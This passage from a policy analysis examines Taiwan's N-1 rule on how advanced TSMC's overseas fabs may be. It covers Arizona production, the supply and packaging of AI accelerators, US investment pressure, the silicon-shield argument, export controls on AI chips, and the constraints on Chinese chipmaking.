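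The main objection to the rule is that TSMC would start new processes in Taiwan anyway. A new process produces many faulty wafers at first, and the engineers who developed it have to work with the fab to find the causes. Most of those engineers work in Taiwan, and TSMC's main research centre is in Hsinchu. The fab can be in another city, as TSMC started N2 in both Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, at the other end of the island. But engineers can travel between those cities in a few hours, while Arizona is across an ocean and in a different time zone.

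The timetable supports the objection for N-1. The rule would have allowed TSMC to make N5-generation chips abroad once N3 entered production in Taiwan in 2022, but production in Arizona began about two years later. N3 became eligible when N2 production started in the fourth quarter of 2025, and TSMC plans to start making N3 chips in Arizona nearly two years after that. N2 should become eligible in 2028, but TSMC's public target for making it in Arizona is the end of the decade. Each move is later than N-1 requires, and the time needed to build and equip a fab in the United States seems enough to explain the delay.

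If N-1 were what held TSMC back, its overseas fabs should start each process soon after it becomes eligible, and so far they have not. TSMC may still have chosen its schedule with the rule in mind, since it plans fabs years in advance and would have little reason to propose one that the government was likely to reject.

Under TSMC's count of generations, an N-2 rule would delay N3 production in Arizona from 2027 until A14 arrived in Taiwan, and N2 production there until about 2030 or 2031. Customers would have to wait for American production or keep ordering from Taiwan. The disagreement between officials over one generation therefore has more practical effect than whether N-1 exists at all.

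In answering the objection, the government partly concedes it. Lin pointed out that most of TSMC's research and development staff remain in Taiwan and said that this matches what the government requires. According to 何, Kung Ming-hsin, Kuo's successor as economy minister, said that no number of new American fabs would match Taiwan's total capacity and that TSMC had 16 fabs planned in Taiwan. Both arguments suggest that TSMC's own choices already keep its base in Taiwan, but don't show that a rule is needed to keep it there.

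A better argument for the rule is that those choices could change. Wei's report that defect density in Arizona is almost equal to Taiwan's suggests that distance is becoming less of an obstacle for established processes. If TSMC also moved more research staff to the United States, or if its customers and the American government pressed it to start new processes there sooner, N-1 would begin to constrain it. At the current pace, TSMC could bring N3-type transfers forward by nearly two years before reaching the limit. Chen criticizes the government for leaving these decisions to companies and wants comprehensive oversight instead.

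For that purpose, the rule would need to be in a regulation that defined a generation and fixed the date of the test. TSMC could then plan its fabs around a known limit and point to it when a foreign government asked for more. But a regulation would be harder to adjust when TSMC changed its roadmap, and a strict version could push customers towards Intel or Samsung. An unwritten policy leaves the government free to judge each project, but it allowed Kuo to reverse the official position within two months without changing any law.

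## What the rules do to the supply of AI chips

Under the N-1 rule, TSMC may make most of today's AI chips in the United States, because their designers rarely use its newest process. An N-2 rule would keep production of some of these chips in Taiwan longer. Under either rule, the chips need advanced packaging, which TSMC does mostly in Taiwan.

### From design to finished module

An AI accelerator is a chip built to train or run AI models. Nvidia and other companies design accelerators mostly in the United States, each for a particular TSMC process. A fab then spends several months printing the design on wafers, which workers test and cut into separate dies.

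Advanced packaging joins these dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In TSMC's version, CoWoS, the dies and memory sit side by side on a thin layer of fine wiring. The short connections matter because an accelerator can calculate faster than ordinary memory can supply data. Packaging also allows a chip to exceed the size limit of a single die. A scanner can print only about 850 square millimetres in one exposure, so Nvidia's Blackwell joins two dies of nearly that size. According to 华尔街见闻, TSMC already mass-produces packages five times as large as one exposure and is developing versions nine and 14 times as large.

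Companies already do several of these steps outside Taiwan. The memory comes mainly from South Korea, server makers have assembly plants in Mexico and the United States, and TSMC's first Arizona fab makes N4 wafers. Packaging is harder to find elsewhere. Wei said in July 2026 that TSMC's packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth", and welcomed Intel's rival technology, EMIB-T.

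TSMC was still applying for permits for a packaging plant in Arizona in early 2026, according to a company statement quoted by SemiWiki. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC to build 3 more advanced packaging fabs in Chiayi Science Park* (2026) reports that the company is adding three plants to its site in Chiayi, Taiwan. The N-1 rule does not explain this difference, because it is based on process generations, and packaging is not part of that sequence.

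### Which accelerators could come from Arizona

The table shows when each rule would let TSMC make the main accelerators abroad. It counts A16 as part of the N2 generation, as TSMC does.

| Accelerator | Process | Allowed abroad under N-1 | Allowed abroad under N-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell (2024) | A version of N4 | Now | Now |
| Amazon Trainium3 (2025) | N3 family | Now | When A14 starts, planned for 2028 |
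| Nvidia Rubin (2026) | N3 family | Now | When A14 starts, planned for 2028 |
| Nvidia Feynman (planned for 2028) | A16, according to press reports | When A14 starts, planned for 2028 | About 2030 or 2031 |

When Blackwell, Trainium3 and Rubin came out, each used a process generation that was, or soon would be, one behind TSMC's newest. Their large dies are a reason to wait until a process has few defects. Feynman may be an exception. If Nvidia launches it on A16 before A14 enters production, the chip will use TSMC's newest generation, and the N-1 rule will at first keep its production in Taiwan.

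N-2 would mainly affect N3, the generation AI customers find hardest to get. TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a process once it reaches its target, but it is adding more for N3. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei gave AI and high-performance computing as the reason. The new N3 fabs include one in Arizona and one in Japan, where production is due in 2028. Under N-2, neither could start before A14 did, so Arizona could lose up to a year of production during a shortage.

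### Arizona's capacity beside Taiwan's

TSMC originally planned its first Arizona fab for 20,000 wafers a month. In 2022 it said the first two fabs together would make more than 600,000 wafers a year. That is about 3.5% of its total 2024 capacity of roughly 17 million wafers. The total includes many old processes, so Arizona's share of advanced capacity is higher.

Even one fab can make a lot of accelerators. A wafer has room for about 65 dies of Blackwell's size. If half of them failed, 20,000 wafers a month would still give nearly eight million good dies a year, enough for almost four million Blackwells at two dies each. The real number is much lower because Apple and others also use the fab, but wafers may not be the main limit on American supply. When Nvidia and TSMC showed the first Blackwell wafer from Arizona in October 2025, the wafer still had to go to Taiwan for packaging.

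Arizona's role will grow as newer processes arrive. In 2025 TSMC expected about 30% of its capacity for 2-nanometre and newer processes to be there once it had completed its plans, then worth US$165 billion. It has since enlarged those plans, but in October 2026 it also expected to build 13 wafer and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years, compared with five or six abroad. Kung, the economy minister, has good grounds for predicting that the US is unlikely to match TSMC's capacity in Taiwan (Focus Taiwan, *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity*, 2026).

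Cost also favours production in Taiwan. TSMC expects its new overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin by two to three percentage points at first and by three to four later. It can afford this, since its margin was nearly 68% in the second quarter of 2026, but it would have less reason to build abroad without pressure from customers and governments.

### American pressure and the US$265 billion plan

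In September 2025 US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick proposed that half of the chips Americans use should come from American fabs. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said Taiwan would not agree. Early in 2026 Lutnick spoke of moving 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States, which Cheng called impossible.

That January's trade deal contains no such quota. The United States cut its tariff on Taiwanese goods to 15%, and Taiwanese companies promised US$250 billion of direct investment. Taiwan's government promised credit guarantees for another US$250 billion, to bring suppliers too. The deal also rewards companies for building American fabs by letting them import some chips without paying the special chip tariffs. A company may import up to 2.5 times a fab's planned capacity while building it, and 1.5 times once it is complete. For a fab of 20,000 wafers a month, the limit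 is 50,000 wafers a month during construction and 30,000 afterward.

TSMC's plan for Arizona has grown in three steps:

- US$65 billion for the first three fabs;
- US$100 billion, announced in March 2025, for three more fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre, according to The Tribune;
- another US$100 billion, announced on 16 July 2026, for about four more plants.

The US Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) counts 12 wafer and packaging plants and presents the latest increase as a result of the trade deal. Wei attributed the increase to demand from American customers. Both probably played a part, since the tariff terms make it cheaper to meet that demand from Arizona. Fortune (2026) describes the last four plants as fabrication plants, but Wei agreed on the earnings call that the number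 included packaging. Wei gave no firm schedule, but the new fabs are for 2-nanometre and newer processes, so under N-1 none could start production before A14 does in Taiwan.

The American government's best argument is that a war or blockade could cut off most of the world's advanced chips at once. A fab takes years to build, so the United States would have to start long before a crisis. Packaging is the weakness in its current position, because American production would survive a blockade only if every later step could also take place outside Taiwan. TSMC's ten-year packaging deal with the American company Amkor, which Focus Taiwan reported in June 2026, is meant to help, and so is the packaging plant planned for Arizona.

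The Taiwanese government can reply that N-1 already allows most of what Washington needs. American fabs are allowed to make the chips that do most AI work today, and with a lag of one generation, customers can still get accelerators, though they use some extra electricity. Taiwan keeps the newest process at the stage when production and the research behind it depend most on each other. TSMC already keeps this stage in Taiwan for its own reasons, and reserves land there for its newest process.

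Critics in Taiwan fear that the industry will hollow out even if every fab complies. The promised US$250 billion of direct investment equals roughly a quarter of Taiwan's annual economic output. *Led by TSMC, January-July outbound investments soar 200%* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) reports that approved investment abroad tripled in the first seven months of 2026, mainly because of TSMC. Suppliers and experienced engineers may follow the fabs abroad.

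The critics are right that N-1 offers little protection against hollowing out. It limits how advanced an overseas fab may be, but not how much it may produce. TSMC could comply by running its newest process at a single small fab in Taiwan and moving everything else abroad. For now, the company's building plans are better evidence against hollowing out than the rule, but they extend only a few years ahead.

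### The silicon shield

The silicon shield is the idea that the world's dependence on chips made in Taiwan deters an attack on it or draws help to it. The argument has four steps:

1. Taiwan makes chips that other countries could not replace for years.
2. A war or blockade would stop their production.
3. The loss would badly hurt China as well as the United States and its allies.
4. China's leaders therefore hold back, and other governments have a reason to help defend Taiwan.

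The first two steps are well supported. Rivals would need years to catch up, and fabs need a constant supply of power, chemicals and spare parts. Taiwan imports most of its fuel. In April 2026, during the disruption in the Middle East, TSMC told investors that the government had secured enough liquefied natural gas through at least May, only weeks away.

The third step is weaker for AI accelerators than for chips in general. American rules already prevent Chinese companies from buying the best accelerators without a licence, so China has fewer of them to lose than the United States does. A war could narrow the American lead in AI. China would still lose many other chips and a large trading partner.

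The fourth step is the hardest to test. China's government regards Taiwan as its own territory and might accept very large losses to take it. Chips, the American military or the difficulty of landing an army across the strait could explain why China has not attacked so far.

A common objection is that dependence also gives other countries a reason to move production away. The Arizona fabs are evidence for this. Fear of losing Taiwan's chips is supposed to bring Taiwan help, but it has also led the American government to seek a replacement. If Arizona could meet American needs, the United States would have less to lose from a war over Taiwan.

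Supporters of the shield can answer that dependence on Taiwan goes beyond its existing fabs. Without the research staff in Taiwan, TSMC's Arizona fabs could keep making their current chips but would struggle to start the next generation. This is the best reason to connect N-1 with the shield, but it holds only while TSMC's research stays in Taiwan, which N-1 does not require.

### Who may buy the finished chips

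The secrecy law and the N-1 rule control know-how and factory location, so they affect which countries can make advanced chips some years from now. Export controls, rather than these rules, govern who can buy accelerators and obtain computing power today.

In 2024, for example, TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after a die TSMC had made turned up in Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. Huawei had benefited from TSMC's manufacturing without needing its process recipes or a fab abroad.

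The main American control on such sales, the foreign direct product rule, extends American export law to certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or machines. TSMC uses American machines, so the rule can cover an accelerator whether its wafer comes from Hsinchu or Arizona. Moving production to Arizona would therefore do little to change who may lawfully buy the chips, though it would put the fab itself under American jurisdiction.

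Taiwan's own controls have been narrower. In June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, to its export control list, so Taiwanese companies now need a permit to send controlled goods to either (TechInsights, *Taiwan's Export Controls on Huawei and SMIC*, 2025). But a list of named companies is easy to evade through an unlisted buyer.

Taiwan also did not treat unauthorised sales of AI chips to China as a crime in themselves, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026). Prosecutors had to find another offence, such as falsifying documents. They used this approach in August 2026 against nine people, including employees of Nvidia and the server maker Super Micro. *Taiwan says it is working with the US to stop AI servers* (Stan, 2026) reports that prosecutors accuse the nine of using false paperwork to ship 74 servers with Nvidia B300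 chips to China through Japan and Indonesia. Customs stopped a further 56 from leaving Taiwan.

In October 2026 Taiwan's government said it would add AI servers and the latest chips to its list of controlled exports. Smugglers would then face up to five years in prison under the Foreign Trade Act, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*. In November the economics ministry planned to align its rules with the US foreign direct product rule, according to Chuang's *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (2026). Prosecutors could then bring charges under Taiwanese law for some sales that now break only American law.

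On 6 December the ministry said it was still studying wider controls and discussing them with companies. It based this work on the trade agreement with the United States, which gives Taiwan a strong reason to act but also exposes the government to the charge that Washington is writing its trade policy. A researcher quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings* (2026) recommended that Taiwan check older American listings for gaps in its own but not adopt every one automatically.

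### What holds Chinese chipmaking back

China is far behind in AI hardware. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has the computing power of about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022. Epoch expects the site to reach the equivalent of about 141,000 by early 2028. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100's worth of computing, while Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server needs at most about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, though the two figures may not count exactly the same equipment. China has plenty of electricity, so the number of chips is a more serious limit than power.

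Epoch AI attributes Huawei's shortage of AI chips mainly to memory. It estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei and gets nearly three times as much computing from each gigabyte, so its total computing output is a little over 200 times Huawei's. By 2028, Epoch expects the memory gap to shrink to 11 times as Chinese production grows, but the gap in computing per gigabyte to widen to nine times, leaving Nvidia about 100 times ahead. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that even if Huawei increased its output a hundredfold by 2027, it would produce less than half as much as Nvidia.

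The widening performance gap reflects Huawei's manufacturing process, which Epoch AI describes as stuck in the 5–7-nanometre class. The Netherlands has not allowed ASML to sell EUV scanners to China, and American rules restrict other tools. SMIC can print fine patterns with older scanners by exposing the same layer several times, but each extra exposure adds cost and chances for error. Software is a separate problem. In another analysis, Epoch AI describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, so developers prefer Western chips when they can get them.

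Evidence that Taiwan's secrecy law has slowed China is much weaker. The two new offences date from December 2023, when SMIC was already making 7-nanometre-class chips and the main limits on equipment were in place. Both the law and the equipment limits could explain China's slow progress since then, but the equipment limits are enough to explain it on their own. No reported conviction under the new offences concerns a transfer to China, and nobody can count the thefts that the law deterred.

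Know-how has still mattered to Chinese chipmaking. TSMC sued SMIC over trade secrets in the 2000s and won a settlement in 2009. In 2017 SMIC hired Liang Mong-song, a former senior research director at TSMC, and SMIC later reached the 7-nanometre class without EUV. This suggests experienced people can help a company get more from its existing machines, but it does not show how much of SMIC's progress came from TSMC's knowledge.

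The secrets most useful to China today may therefore be those for N7, N5 and packaging, which Chinese companies could apply sooner than those for N2. The core key technology list covers all of these, but the N-1 rule doesn't protect them because it allows TSMC to use them abroad. If China made its own production-ready EUV scanners, Chinese fabs could use much more of what TSMC knows about N3 and N2, and the secrecy law would matter more than it does now. In late 2025, press reports described a prototype scanner in Shenzhen, built by a team that included former ASML engineers, which had not yet made working chips.
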